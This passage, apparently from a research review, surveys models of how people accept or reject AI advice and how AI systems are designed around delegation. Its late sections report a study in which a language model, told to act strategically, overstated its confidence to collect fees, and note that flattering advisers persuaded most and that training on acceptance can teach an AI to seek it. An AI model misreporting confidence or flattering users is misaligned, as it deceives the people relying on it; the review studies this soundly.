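Participants were randomly assigned to the large penalty, so the difference in behaviour can reasonably be attributed to it. It is less clear that the penalty changed their belief in the AI. With a merged probability of 0.8 and no distortion, the gap in value between accepting and rejecting would be 0.9 at low stakes and 1.8 at high stakes. With the fitted distortions, the gaps are 1.32 and 1.23, so the distortion almost exactly cancels the larger penalty's effect in the formula. Participants may have trusted the AI less when errors were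 penalised more heavily, or they may have reacted to the penalty less than the formula assumes.

The value of *k* is also hard to interpret by itself. Adjusted naive Bayes raises the odds of each opinion to the power *γ*, and the distortion raises the merged odds to the power *k*. The predictions therefore depend only on the product of *γ* and *k*, and no amount of data can determine the two separately. For example, a *k* of 1.99 with a *γ* of 0.30 gives practically the same predictions as a *k* of 0.63 with a *γ* of 0.95. The model can't distinguish someone who discounts both opinions and then exaggerates the result from someone who takes both nearly at face value and then plays the result down. Similarly, *A* in Wang and colleagues' version is the sum of one parameter for accepting and another for rejecting, and the data can determine only the sum. The model therefore has five parameters,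 but the data can determine only three numbers.

Their comparison of final beliefs avoids this particular problem because those beliefs depend on the product of *γ* and *k*. But citing 1.99 and 0.63 as measurements of how people distort probabilities would be a mistake. Wang and colleagues note that, once the model included the person's own judgment, distorting the probabilities did not significantly change its accuracy.

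### One framework for several kinds of help

The two-part model requires a recommendation and a stated confidence, so it cannot cover an AI that only points out which facts matter. *Decoding AI's Nudge* treats three kinds of AI help in the same way, as changes to the weights a person would give the facts when deciding alone.

A participant might have to judge from a patient's records whether the patient has diabetes. If her weighted sum is −0.3, which corresponds to a 43% probability, she would say no. The AI says yes. In the framework, each weight rises by the AI's confidence multiplied by a number that describes how readily this person follows AI. If that number is 0.4 for every fact and the AI is 90% confident, each weight rises by 0.36. With two facts that score 0.6 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the sum rises by 0.36 × 1.1, to about 0.10. The probability is now 52%, so she says yes.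 If the AI had been only 60% confident, the probability would have reached 49% and she would have kept her answer. For someone who distrusts AI, the number is negative, so the AI's yes would lower the sum.

The shift depends on the patient's scores as well as on the advice, so, oddly, the participant's answer hardly changes when the patient has low scores on every fact, whatever the AI recommends.

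When people answer before they see the advice, the framework uses one set of shifts for advice that agrees with their answer and another for advice that contradicts it. When the AI shows only an explanation, it highlights the most influential facts, and the framework assumes that the person splits their attention between those facts and the rest. Suppose the highlighted facts alone suggest a 73% chance of diabetes and the others alone suggest 20%. A person who gives both groups equal attention arrives at an average of about 47% and answers no, while a person who gives the highlighted facts 60% of their attention arrives at 52% and answers yes.

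In the experiment, 202 participants each judged 30 patients. Fifty-three worked alone, and the rest each had one kind of help from a boosted-tree classifier that was right 87% of the time. The researchers fitted the shifts to half of each person's decisions and predicted the other half. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, with the share of decisions predicted correctly in brackets.

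| Help from the AI | Weight-shifting framework | Logistic regression | Two-part model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and confidence from the start | 0.435 (80.0%) | 0.522 (75.3%) | 0.573 (73.9%) |
| Recommendation after the person's own answer | 0.413 (82.5%) | 0.446 (80.9%) | – |
| Explanation only | 0.563 (71.5%) | 0.549 (72.8%) | – |

The framework performed best by a clear margin when the recommendation appeared from the start, and by a narrow margin when people answered first. It did slightly worse than logistic regression on these two measures when the AI gave only an explanation.

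Some of the framework's advantage over logistic regression probably comes from extra data rather than from a better account of how advice works. The framework started with what it had learned from the 53 people who worked alone. Logistic regression was fitted separately to about 15 decisions from each person, and its accuracy fell quickly with fewer. The framework's head start is still useful for predicting a new user's behaviour from a few choices, but a fairer test of the theory would also train logistic regression on the unaided group's data.

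The fitted shifts also differed between people. Those who did best on a three-question test of reflective thinking moved further towards recommendations shown from the start than those who answered intuitively. The researchers suggest that reflective people noticed how good the AI was. But highlighted facts swayed intuitive people more than moderately reflective ones.

### Trust as a hidden state

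Both of these models treat a person as unchanging over a series of cases. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave participants feedback after every case and used a hidden Markov model to describe how their behaviour shifted in response. In such a model, a person is always in one of a few unobservable states, and her chance of moving to another depends on her current state but not on how she reached it.

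The model consists of three linked formulas. The first gives the probability of starting in each trust state, based on the person's background and the first case. The second gives the probability of moving between states, based on the new case and the last outcome (whether the AI was right and whether the person had accepted its suggestion). The third gives the probability of accepting the AI's suggestion, based on the current state, the case and the last outcome. Li and colleagues tried between two and six states and settled on three, which they labelled low, medium and high trust according to how often people accept suggestions in each.

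A made-up example shows how a hidden state can be inferred from choices. Suppose people accept 40% of suggestions in the low state, 70% in the medium state and 95% in the high state, and that a new user is equally likely to be in any of them. Her chance of accepting the first suggestion is then 68%. If she rejects it, the probabilities of the three states become 63%, 32% and 5%, because people in the low state reject most often. Her chance of accepting the next suggestion falls to 52%, before accounting for any change of state. The transition formula then adjusts the probabilities of the three states according to whether she was right to reject.

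The data came from 245 participants, who each judged 20 cases, deciding whether the person in each case earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was again a set of boosted trees, and participants saw its prediction without a confidence figure. The researchers picked each participant's cases so that the AI was right on 15 and wrong on five. Participants gained 10 points for a right answer and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one.

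The hidden Markov model predicted individual choices better than all the other models tested. These included logistic regression and a neural network designed for sequences, which both used the same information about the person, the case and the last outcome. Another model used a fixed equation for how trust rises and falls. It sometimes predicted how many people would accept the advice at each point in the series about as well as the hidden Markov model did, but it was clearly worse at predicting which people would accept it.

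Li and colleagues present their model as an account of reliance driven by emotion, in contrast to models in which people weigh costs and benefits. Their evidence for that contrast is weaker than their evidence that the model predicts well. The cost-benefit rival, which they adapted from Wang and colleagues' work, estimates the AI's accuracy from its past results, giving more weight to recent ones, and applies the softmax rule. It has no term for the person's own view of the case, although including that view had improved the earlier model, and it uses no information about the person or the case. A cost-benefit model with these additions might have predicted much better.

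Li and colleagues also removed inputs one at a time. Leaving the last outcome out of either the transition formula or the acceptance formula made the predictions significantly worse. Leaving the details of the case out of the acceptance formula made little difference. Having just been right or wrong therefore seems to affect a person's next choice both directly and by changing her state.

The fitted transitions partly match what one would expect of trust. People in the high state who had just accepted a suggestion were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay in that state if the suggestion had been right than if it had been wrong. With the larger penalty, people in every state were 1.6 to 4.3 points more likely to stay where they were.

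Other transitions are harder to explain. Among people in the low-trust state who had just accepted a suggestion, those who found it was right were 19 percentage points *more* likely to stay in that state than those who found it was wrong. People accept least often in this state, so the estimate may rest on few cases. Alternatively, the state may not reflect low trust. It was named only for its acceptance rate, and people may also accept few suggestions because they are confident in themselves or answer carelessly.

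Researchers could check whether a model's hidden state represents trust by asking people directly. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each case, once they have learned whether their decision was right. If the hidden state represents trust, it should rise and fall with such ratings. However, asking about trust regularly may make people think about the AI more than they otherwise would.

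### Managers who move apart

Researchers have also followed 875 store managers over time and fitted a hidden Markov model to their decisions at work, modelling how willing each was to delegate tasks to an AI. The managers tended to split into two groups. Those who saw the AI as capable were very willing to delegate and worked with it more and more, while the others reduced its role.

The explanation is a feedback loop. Managers keep judging how well the AI performs, and their judgment changes how willing they are to delegate, which in turn affects how capable they think the AI is. Kumar and colleagues' simulated students diverged in a similar way, because those who stopped asking for advice no longer saw the AI's successes. Li and colleagues' participants were not in such a loop, because they saw the AI's suggestion and the right answer whatever they did.

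If managers do split like this, a model with one set of parameters for everyone can be misleading. If half of them delegated 90% of their decisions and half delegated 10%, the model would predict 50%, a rate at which no manager delegates. Managers who were more willing to delegate also tended to perform better. The AI may have helped them, but capable managers may also be quicker to see what an AI is good for.

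### Learning what the AI's confidence means

Participants who get feedback can also learn how to read the AI's confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, modelled this with a formula closely related to the distortion in the two-part model:

log-odds of the person's belief = *t* + *w* × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence.

The slope *w* has the same function as *k*. The new term, *t*, is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief at every level of confidence. Both change after each case. Baseline trust changes by a learning rate multiplied by the error in the person's belief. The slope changes by its own learning rate multiplied by the same error and by the log-odds of the AI's stated confidence, so a mistake changes the slope more when the AI's stated confidence was high.

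According to the fitted model, the average participant began with *t* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, so when the AI stated 90% confidence, she would have believed there was an 89% chance it was right. If it was wrong, *t* would drop to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59, using the average learning rates after an error for people who had an overconfident AI (0.46 for *t* and 0.05 for *w*). The next time the AI stated 90%, she would believe there was an 82% chance it was right.

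In the experiment, 200 people watched moving dots, saw a simulated AI's answer about which colour was more common, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time. The table compares participants' accuracy in the first ten and last ten of 50 rounds.

| AI's stated confidence | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
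|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (low when the AI was right) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for figures that were too high or too low, but 44% of those with the reversed AI never learned to reverse its figures. Their fitted slope ended near zero, so they had only stopped believing the figures. The people who did learn ended with a slope of −2.15.

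The model matched 75% of participants' choices, compared with 50% for guessing. It has six parameters per person, fitted to that person's 50 choices. The result shows that a simple learning rule is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but there was no rival model for comparison, so other rules might be enough too. The task also left out the person's own judgment, which was very important in the loan experiment.

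### Choosing between an AI and a person

Unlike the models above, which use only people's choices, evidence-accumulation models also use how long people took to choose. In the best-known version, the drift-diffusion model, a preference starts between two boundaries, one for each option. It moves with random wobbles until it reaches a boundary, and the person chooses that option. The drift rate is the preference's average speed and direction. If the boundaries are 3 units apart and the preference starts halfway, then without the wobbles it would reach a boundary in 1.5 seconds at a drift rate of 1 unit per second, and in 3 seconds at 0.5. Placing the boundaries further apart represents more caution, and starting closer to one of them represents an initial bias. A final parameter covers time spent on other things, such as reading and moving the mouse.

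Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, fitted such a model to 102 Colombian university students, who read 30 imaginary situations and chose whether to seek guidance from an AI such as ChatGPT or from a person. The drift was −1.26 (towards the AI) in factual matters and 0.70 (towards the person) in social matters. The starting point was 0.52 in both, almost exactly halfway between the two choices. They conclude that the difference between factual and social matters comes mainly from how quickly evidence builds up, with little initial bias.

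The model could hardly have led to any other conclusion about bias. The drift and the distance between boundaries can vary between situations, but the starting point, which represents bias, has a single value for all of them. Any difference in bias between factual and social matters would therefore have had to appear as something else.

The measurements raise further doubts. Students answered with a slider running from complete preference for the AI to complete preference for the person, so response times include the time spent deciding how far to move it. The AI was always on the left, so an apparent bias towards the AI could be a bias towards that side. The researchers treat a strong correlation between drift rates and slider positions (0.74 on average within each student) as support for the model. But they estimated the drift rates partly from choices made with the same slider, so a strong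 correlation was already likely.

The finding that these students preferred an AI for facts and a person for social matters does not depend on the model. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the students received no advice after making them.

### Different explanations with similar fits

A model can fit choices well because it includes the right inputs, even if people do not combine them as it describes. Researchers can test how strongly a good fit supports a model's account of how people decide by comparing models that use the same inputs but make different psychological assumptions.

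Kovach and colleagues did this for their age-guessing experiment. Two of their models differ in how people respond to an AI's recommendation. Under the contraction rule, a person moves part of the way towards a typical belief for that recommendation. Under inertial updating, she moves part of the way to the nearest belief that is consistent with the recommendation, and does not move if her belief is already consistent with it. Suppose the AI's recommendation is "more likely over 21" and the typical belief is a 75% chance of being over 21. Suppose also that any belief of 50% or more is consistent with the recommendation, and that people move 40% of the way. Someone who starts at 10% then moves to 36% under the contraction rule and to 26% under inertial updating. Someone who starts at 60% moves to 66% under the contraction rule and stays at 60% under inertial updating.

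These models describe quite different thought processes. Yet when Kovach and colleagues fitted each participant separately, the contraction rule and a version of inertial updating with personal cut-offs had average errors on held-out data that did not reliably differ. They say they are comparing how well the formulas fit, not trying to identify the psychological process behind them.

They also measured how restrictive each model is, meaning how many conceivable patterns of behaviour it rules out. A good fit is stronger evidence for a model that rules out more. The simplest version of inertial updating was the most restrictive, with one parameter compared with three for the Bayesian-style model and four for the contraction rule, and it still predicted the average pattern better than the Bayesian-style model. However, its predictions for individuals were less accurate than those of the version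 with personal cut-offs.

Removing one component at a time also shows which components a particular model needs. When Gao and Lee removed the margin that operators must cross before they switch, the model fitted the data far worse. A different model might not need that component, however. The most direct evidence would come from experiments that alter one supposed process and leave the others alone. For instance, if the boundaries in a drift-diffusion model represent caution, telling people to hurry should bring the boundaries closer together without changing the drift.

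Knowing why people reject advice matters mainly for changing their behaviour. Evidence of the AI's accuracy might help if people reject good advice at high stakes because they doubt the AI, but probably not if they simply respond weakly to penalties. For only predicting acceptance, logistic regression is a reasonable first choice when there is plenty of data.

### Advisers that hold a conversation

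The models of acceptance were fitted to people's responses to classifiers or simulations that gave a short answer, sometimes with a number. A language model can give arguments for its answer over several messages, and recent experiments suggest which parts of the fitted models might also apply to advice from language models.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how reliance changes over repeated conversations, though they did not fit a choice model. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the assistant argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a consistently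 helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

A hidden Markov model like Li and colleagues' uses the last outcome as an input, which is missing when people never learn the outcome. A model without that input may be more realistic for many questions people ask a chatbot.

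Jones and colleagues also found that reliance started high and fell only when the assistant turned out to be wrong. It did not gradually rise when the assistant was helpful. Li and colleagues' fitted transitions show something similar for a simple classifier. When people had accepted a suggestion, finding that it was right made them less likely to drop to a lower state but no more likely to climb to a higher one. In both cases, errors seem to change reliance more than successes do, perhaps because people expected the AI to be right.

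Conversations were also considerably more persuasive than a bare statement of the assistant's answer. In the fourth experiment, participants trusted language-model advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Advisers that flattered people tended to be the most successful. None of the fitted models has a term for how an AI argues, so they would predict the same acceptance for two assistants with the same accuracy and stated confidence.

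Stated confidence may be a poor input for these systems. *AI, Take the Wheel* recorded 24 matches of a question-answering game in which 23 human experts played with 16 AI agents. Experts and AI did better together than either did alone. The experts missed 3.7% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion and followed misleading ones in 1.5%. But when a person and an agent disagreed, the agent's reported confidence was little better than chance at indicating who was right. Someone who gave that confidence the weight it has in the two-part model would be relying on it in the cases where it was least informative.

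In the matches, the same group of experts made 387 decisions about whether to delegate and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer. Researchers could use records like these to fit one model to both kinds of decision and test whether a person's sensitivity to the AI's accuracy is the same in each.

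## Building AI systems around a predicted delegation choice

A designer who can predict when people will rely on an AI can build the AI around that prediction. The loan officer's bank might prefer an AI that does best on the applications she is likely to leave to it, even if it does worse on the others.

### Accuracy on the answers people accept

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate. In their model, the user sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then follows the threshold rule to either accept the answer without further work or solve the task herself. In their main example, a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, solving the task takes effort worth 0.5, and she never makes mistakes. She should therefore accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least 75%.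 Below that she ignores the AI, so its accuracy on those cases makes no difference to her.

Suppose that two AIs with calibrated confidence each handle 100 cases.

| | Cases with 95% confidence | Remaining cases | Overall accuracy | User's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate AI | 50 | 50 with 74% confidence | 84.5% | 70 |
| Less accurate AI | 70 | 30 with 50% confidence | 81.5% | 78 |

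The user gains 0.90 on average from each answer she accepts and 0.50 from each case she solves herself. She does better with the less accurate AI because she can safely accept more of its answers.

Bansal and colleagues tried to produce such AIs by training classifiers to maximise the user's expected payoff instead of the classifiers' accuracy. They used records of loans, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths, and modelled the user with the threshold formula. Expected payoff rose on most of the datasets. For a simple model of hospital deaths, it rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points.

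However, the payoff users would actually have received fell on all four of these datasets. For hospital deaths, it dropped from 0.800 to 0.765. The two measures differ because expected payoff depends on the AI's stated confidence. A right answer with 80% confidence counts as 0.6, but a user who accepts it receives 1. Training can therefore raise the expected payoff by making the AI more confident in answers the user would have accepted anyway.

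On the credit-risk data, training produced a model with low confidence on every case, so the user had to solve them all for a payoff of 0.5 each. This was an improvement in expected payoff, which was 0.487 for the original model. But the original model's actual payoff was 0.575, so the user would have been better off with it.

Bansal and colleagues also searched exhaustively through simple two-input models. On the real data, the largest improvement in actual payoff was less than 0.01. Their argument that accuracy is the wrong target is logically sound, but these experiments give little evidence that a better target would help much in practice.

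### When the user cannot tell cases apart

In outright delegation, the user decides whether to delegate based only on what she can see of the case. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this with human categories, which are sets of cases that look the same to the user and that she must therefore treat alike. She compares the AI's average error in a category with her own, then delegates either all of its cases or none. The AI may have information that she lacks but may also miss things that are obvious to her.

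Suppose a traveller can let an AI decide how much extra to pay for a refundable ticket. The right amount is $10 for every business trip. For personal trips it is $0 or $8, depending on price trends that only the AI can see. The AI cannot see whether a trip is for business. All four combinations of trip type and price trend are equally likely, and the loss from a decision is the square of its error.

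When the traveller decides alone, she pays $10 for business trips, which is always right. For personal trips she pays $4, which is halfway between the two possible amounts and gives an average squared error of 16.

An AI designed to work alone does best by averaging over the trip types. When the trend points to $0 for a personal trip, the right amount is either $0 or $10, so the AI pays $5. When it points to $8, the AI pays $9. The table compares this AI with one that assumes every trip is personal.

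| AI's answers | Squared error on business trips | Squared error on personal trips | AI deciding alone | AI and traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 or $9 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 6.5 |
| $0 or $8 | 52 | 0 | 26 | 0 |

With either AI, the traveller decides her business trips herself and delegates her personal ones. The AI that pays $5 or $9 is worse for her because it compromises to allow for business trips, which it never handles. The other AI has twice the error when it decides every trip, but it makes no mistakes on the trips she delegates, because it is designed around the fact that those trips are personal.

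Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap in combined error between a user paired with the best stand-alone AI and one paired with the best AI for delegation can be arbitrarily large. In one family of examples, the error grows without limit with the stand-alone AI but stays constant with the AI designed for delegation.

The advantage depends on people delegating as the model predicts. If the traveller delegated her business trips too, the AI that pays $0 or $8 would give her an average squared error of 26 instead of 13. Greenwood and colleagues assume that she knows how well the AI does in each category, from her own experience or other people's. But people often carry a belief about an AI from one kind of task to another, so designers may need to make clear which cases a specialised AI is for.

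### Searching for the best AI to delegate to

To find the best AI for delegation, the designer has to choose which human categories it should serve. The number of possible choices grows extremely fast with the number of features of a case that the user can see. Four yes-or-no features give 16 categories and 65,536 sets of categories, while six features give 64 categories and more than 10 billion billion sets.

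Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every instance in time that grows polynomially with the number of possible cases unless P = NP, which is an open question. They also give efficient methods for two easier kinds of problem. In one, the user or the AI has only a few features that the other cannot see. In the other, the right answer is the sum of a part that depends on what the user sees and a part that depends on what the AI sees, and the two parts vary independently.

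A designer can also release the best stand-alone AI, observe which categories people delegate, retrain the AI on those categories and repeat until nothing changes. In the ticket example, she would find that the traveller delegates only personal trips. Retraining on those trips would produce the AI that pays $0 or $8, which is the best possible design.

Each round of retraining leaves the combined result at least as good as before, but the process can stop at a design that no small change improves, even though a very different one would be better. In one of Greenwood and colleagues' examples, the AI must give one answer in each of two situations. Retraining ends at 0.3 and 0.85, while the best answers are 0.9 and 0.1. This happens because the first version of the AI attracts users in the wrong category, and retraining tailors later versions to them.

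Greenwood and colleagues simulated this process, assuming that the right answer was a weighted sum of the features and that users always delegated correctly. Retraining found the best design 86% of the time when the user saw one feature and the AI saw six, but only 26% of the time when the user saw six and the AI saw one. When both saw many features, the result was usually close to the best even if it was not the best.

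The designer also needs to know the right answers for the delegated cases. Sühr and colleagues studied companies that retrain an AI on people's decisions. This retraining can make the AI worse if those decisions are worse than the AI's suggestions.

### Hiding suggestions that people would reject

A designer can leave the AI's answers unchanged and predict which ones are worth showing. For example, GitHub Copilot suggests code as programmers write, and each suggestion takes time to read even if the programmer rejects it.

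Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, calculate when showing a suggestion saves time. Let *v* be the time it takes to wait for the suggestion and read it, *w* the time it takes to write the code by hand, and *d* the time spent editing a suggestion after accepting it. If the programmer accepts, she saves *w* − *d*, but she spends *v* either way. Showing the suggestion therefore saves time on average only if the probability that she accepts it is above

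*v*/(*w* − *d*).

If *v* is 4 seconds, *w* is 30 and *d* is 10, the suggestion needs at least a 20% chance of acceptance.

The researchers could not predict these times well from Copilot's logs. They could predict the acceptance probability better, so they used it alone and hid suggestions whose predicted probability fell below a cut-off. The first model used only the code written so far, so that Copilot could sometimes avoid generating a suggestion. If that model's prediction was uncertain, Copilot generated the suggestion and used a second model to decide whether to show it.

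They tested the method on the records of 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions from a 2022 version of Copilot. One setting would have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. A stricter setting would have hidden 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%.

These figures make the filter look more precise than it is, because programmers rejected about 78% of all suggestions anyway. The milder setting would have hidden about 6% of the suggestions that programmers accepted, and the stricter one about 20%. Mozannar and colleagues estimate that the stricter setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expect this estimate is too high. Their formula undercounts the accepted suggestions that the filter hides, and correcting this gives a rate of about 38%.

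Hiding suggestions that people tend to reject also raises the acceptance rate almost automatically. A higher rate does not show that programmers work faster, and Mozannar and colleagues did not test the filter on people at work. GitHub has since put a simple version into Copilot and found that similar filters raise acceptance.

Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion depends partly on what she is doing at the time. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled their activity at each suggestion. Adding these labels to the prediction model raised its accuracy from 62% to 84%. A filter that works only from code and keystrokes lacks this information.

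Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, report much higher accuracy using data from 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. On a balanced set of cases, their model correctly predicted 92% of developers' decisions to accept or reject a suggestion. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a language model specialised in code, was right only about half the time on the same task. The two most useful inputs to their model were the version of the programming software and the share of past suggestions that the developer had accepted.

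Neither of those inputs describes the code being suggested. A filter that depends heavily on them may mostly learn which developers often reject suggestions, and then show those developers fewer. Someone who disliked an early version of the tool would have little chance to find out that it had improved. Kumar and colleagues' simulated students got stuck in a similar way when they stopped asking for advice, but here the system would make that choice for the user. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that shows hidden suggestions, and a system could also show a small random share of the suggestions it would otherwise hide.

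### Learning from refused advice

An assistant can learn from a refusal what a person wants, as well as which advice to withhold. If a traveller turns down a gallery that the assistant suggests for her day trip, she may dislike art, or she may like art but be reluctant to change her route.

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant that infers both a person's aims and her biases from her responses to its suggestions. In its choice model, the person first thinks of an action herself, then switches to the suggested one with a probability that depends on how much better it seems to her. The assistant starts with many possible combinations of aims and biases, and after each response it gives more weight to those that made the response likely. It also plans ahead, so it may make a suggestion partly because the response would be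 informative.

For example, suppose the assistant thinks the traveller is equally likely to dislike art or to refuse to go far from her planned route. She would turn down a distant gallery 90% of the time if she disliked art and always if she refused detours, so the assistant learns almost nothing when she turns one down. It then suggests a gallery on her route. She would accept it 10% of the time if she disliked art and 80% of the time if distance was the problem. If she accepts, the probability that distance was the problem rises to about 90%, and the assistant can keep suggesting galleries near her route.

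De Peuter and Kaski tested the assistant only on simulated users. In the trip-planning task, users chose from 100 sights, and about half of the users refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After 18 interactions, trips planned with the assistant were better than those planned by the automated systems used for comparison. In another task, users managed the stock of three products, and some consistently overestimated or underestimated demand.

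| Help with managing stock | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| System that observes the user, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Assistant that only gives advice | 185.5 |
| Assistant that gives advice and can also act | 175.0 |
| Automation that knows the user's aims from the start | 187.6 |

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage to the user's ability to ignore bad advice, whereas an automated system's mistakes take effect. This benefit would be smaller for people who often accept wrong suggestions. The simulated users also followed the same choice model that the assistant used to interpret them. Real people might act for reasons that the model does not include, and the assistant could mistake such a reason for a dislike of art.

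### Choosing the form of support

People may also benefit from different kinds of help. One loan officer might do best with the AI's prediction, another with the opinions of senior colleagues, and a third with no help. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that learns which form of support to give each person, case by case, without earlier data about that person.

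Modiste treats the choice as a bandit problem. Like the algorithm Herrmann and colleagues tested, it favours options it has tried less often. In one version, it finds past cases similar to the current one and calculates how often the person was wrong with each form of support. If the officer was wrong on three of ten similar applications without help and on one of ten with the AI's prediction, Modiste would usually show the prediction.

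Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste in simulations and with 80 people. In one task, people identified animals in pictures by themselves, with an AI's prediction, or with the answers of several human annotators. The researchers made the AI reliable on deer and cats and the annotators reliable on horses and frogs, so no single form of support was always best. In another task, people answered questions on computer science, biology, mathematics and US foreign policy, with or without a language model's answer.

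Personalised support helped when people's differing strengths made different forms of support useful on different cases. In simulations where one form was best for every case, Modiste learned to do as well as always using that form. In the experiments with people, personalisation also helped, but only those who gained from having different kinds of support available.

Modiste learns only from whether a person's final decision was right, and does not predict whether she will accept the AI's answer. It therefore requires the right answer soon after each decision, which is easy to get for pictures of animals but not for loans.

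### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Withholding advice can change how people respond to the advice that remains. Developers increasingly train AI systems to abstain, or give no answer, when a good one is unlikely. In Bansal and colleagues' model, this would make no difference to the user, who already ignores low-confidence answers.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how real people react to an AI that advises selectively. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision, while others received it on only some decisions and knew that the AI advised selectively. The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain, and all the advice it gave was appropriate, so any difference in acceptance came from the experience of selective advice, not from better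 advice. Participants never learned whether their decisions were right.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained. People who did not consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less, though the evidence is weaker. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental effort of comparing the AI's advice with one's own view. Self-described experts found the comparison less of a burden when advice came less often. When they received advice every time, they accepted less of it as the experiment went on, even though it remained good.

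Exploratory evidence also suggests that abstention made the self-described experts' decisions more accurate. But for people with little confidence in their own knowledge, abstention may only take away help they wanted.

These results are a problem for filters that rely on past acceptance, because a choice model fitted to records in which people saw every suggestion may mispredict what they do once the system hides some suggestions. The designer would need to collect new data after introducing the filter and check its effect separately for confident and unconfident users.

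### The Confidence Game

The systems described so far are designed to help the user, but an AI that earns a fee whenever people delegate to it may misreport its confidence. Arghal and colleagues model this as a Confidence Game between a user and an AI agent.

The game has two rounds with one task each, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier software engineer example. The user can spend 0.5 in effort on a task or pay the agent 0.1 to attempt it, and she should delegate if she thinks its chance of success is above 60%. The agent receives the fee whether or not it succeeds. Its chance of success is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one, and only the agent observes whether the task is easy or hard. It reports either high or low confidence, and the user then decides whether to delegate.

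The user does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees over the two rounds. She also does not know whether the agent is able, and finds 80% of tasks easy, or less able, and finds only 20% easy. She updates both beliefs after each round, but she learns whether the agent can complete a task only if she delegates it.

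Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy. If strategic agents also reported honestly, and the user expected this, she would delegate after every report of high confidence. She would blame any failure on bad luck, because agents fail 15% of easy tasks. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence and collect the fee without losing any of her trust, whereas it would earn nothing in that round by reporting honestly.

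The user may still gain from delegating to an agent that might be bluffing. Suppose that, in the last round, she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and that half of its tasks are easy. Strategic agents always report high confidence in this round because they have no future fees to protect. Two-thirds of high-confidence reports then come from easy tasks, and the chance of success after such a report is about 62%, just enough for her to delegate. If she thought the agent had only a 30% chance of being honest, that chance would fall to 56% and she would do the task herself, even if the agent was honest and would probably have succeeded.

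In the first round, a strategic agent also has to consider its reputation. If the user's trust is high enough to survive a failure, the agent always bluffs on hard tasks. If a failure would end her trust, the agent still always bluffs on hard tasks if the current fee matters enough to it compared with the next one. Otherwise, it bluffs on some hard tasks and reports low confidence on the rest. It may also report low confidence on an easy task, but only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest.

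### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues tested how gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, would play the agent. They told it that it was strategic and able, gave it its true chance of success on each task, and instructed it to maximise its payoff. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and on 98% of the easy tasks, so nearly all of the distortion was overstatement.

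In situations where the theory predicts that a strategic agent will always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. When she was certain to delegate after a high report, its estimate of that probability averaged only 68%.

The model also answered real mathematics questions, for which it had to estimate its own chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 to 19 percentage points. Its confidence also distinguished less well between right and wrong answers, with the average difference in confidence between them falling from 29 points to 14.

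Arghal and colleagues estimated the harm by combining the model's reporting in the simple version of the game with a simulated user. If she believed the reports, she would lose 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, she would still lose about 48%, because she could not tell which high reports were bluffs.

The 56% does not measure how often models exaggerate their confidence in ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the model to act strategically. The loss also depends on how the agent is paid. Suppose it earned the fee of 0.1 only when it succeeded and lost 0.02 when it failed. Bluffing on a hard task would then earn it 0.015 − 0.017 = −0.002 on average in that round, slightly less than it would get by reporting low confidence and leaving the task to the user. An easy task would still earn it 0.082 on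 average, so it would have reason to report high confidence on those.

### Training an AI to be accepted

An AI can learn to seek acceptance without being told to if its training rewards acceptance. Companies have an obvious reason to train on acceptance because they can record it immediately and at almost no cost, while a lender may wait a year or more to find out whether a loan was a good decision.

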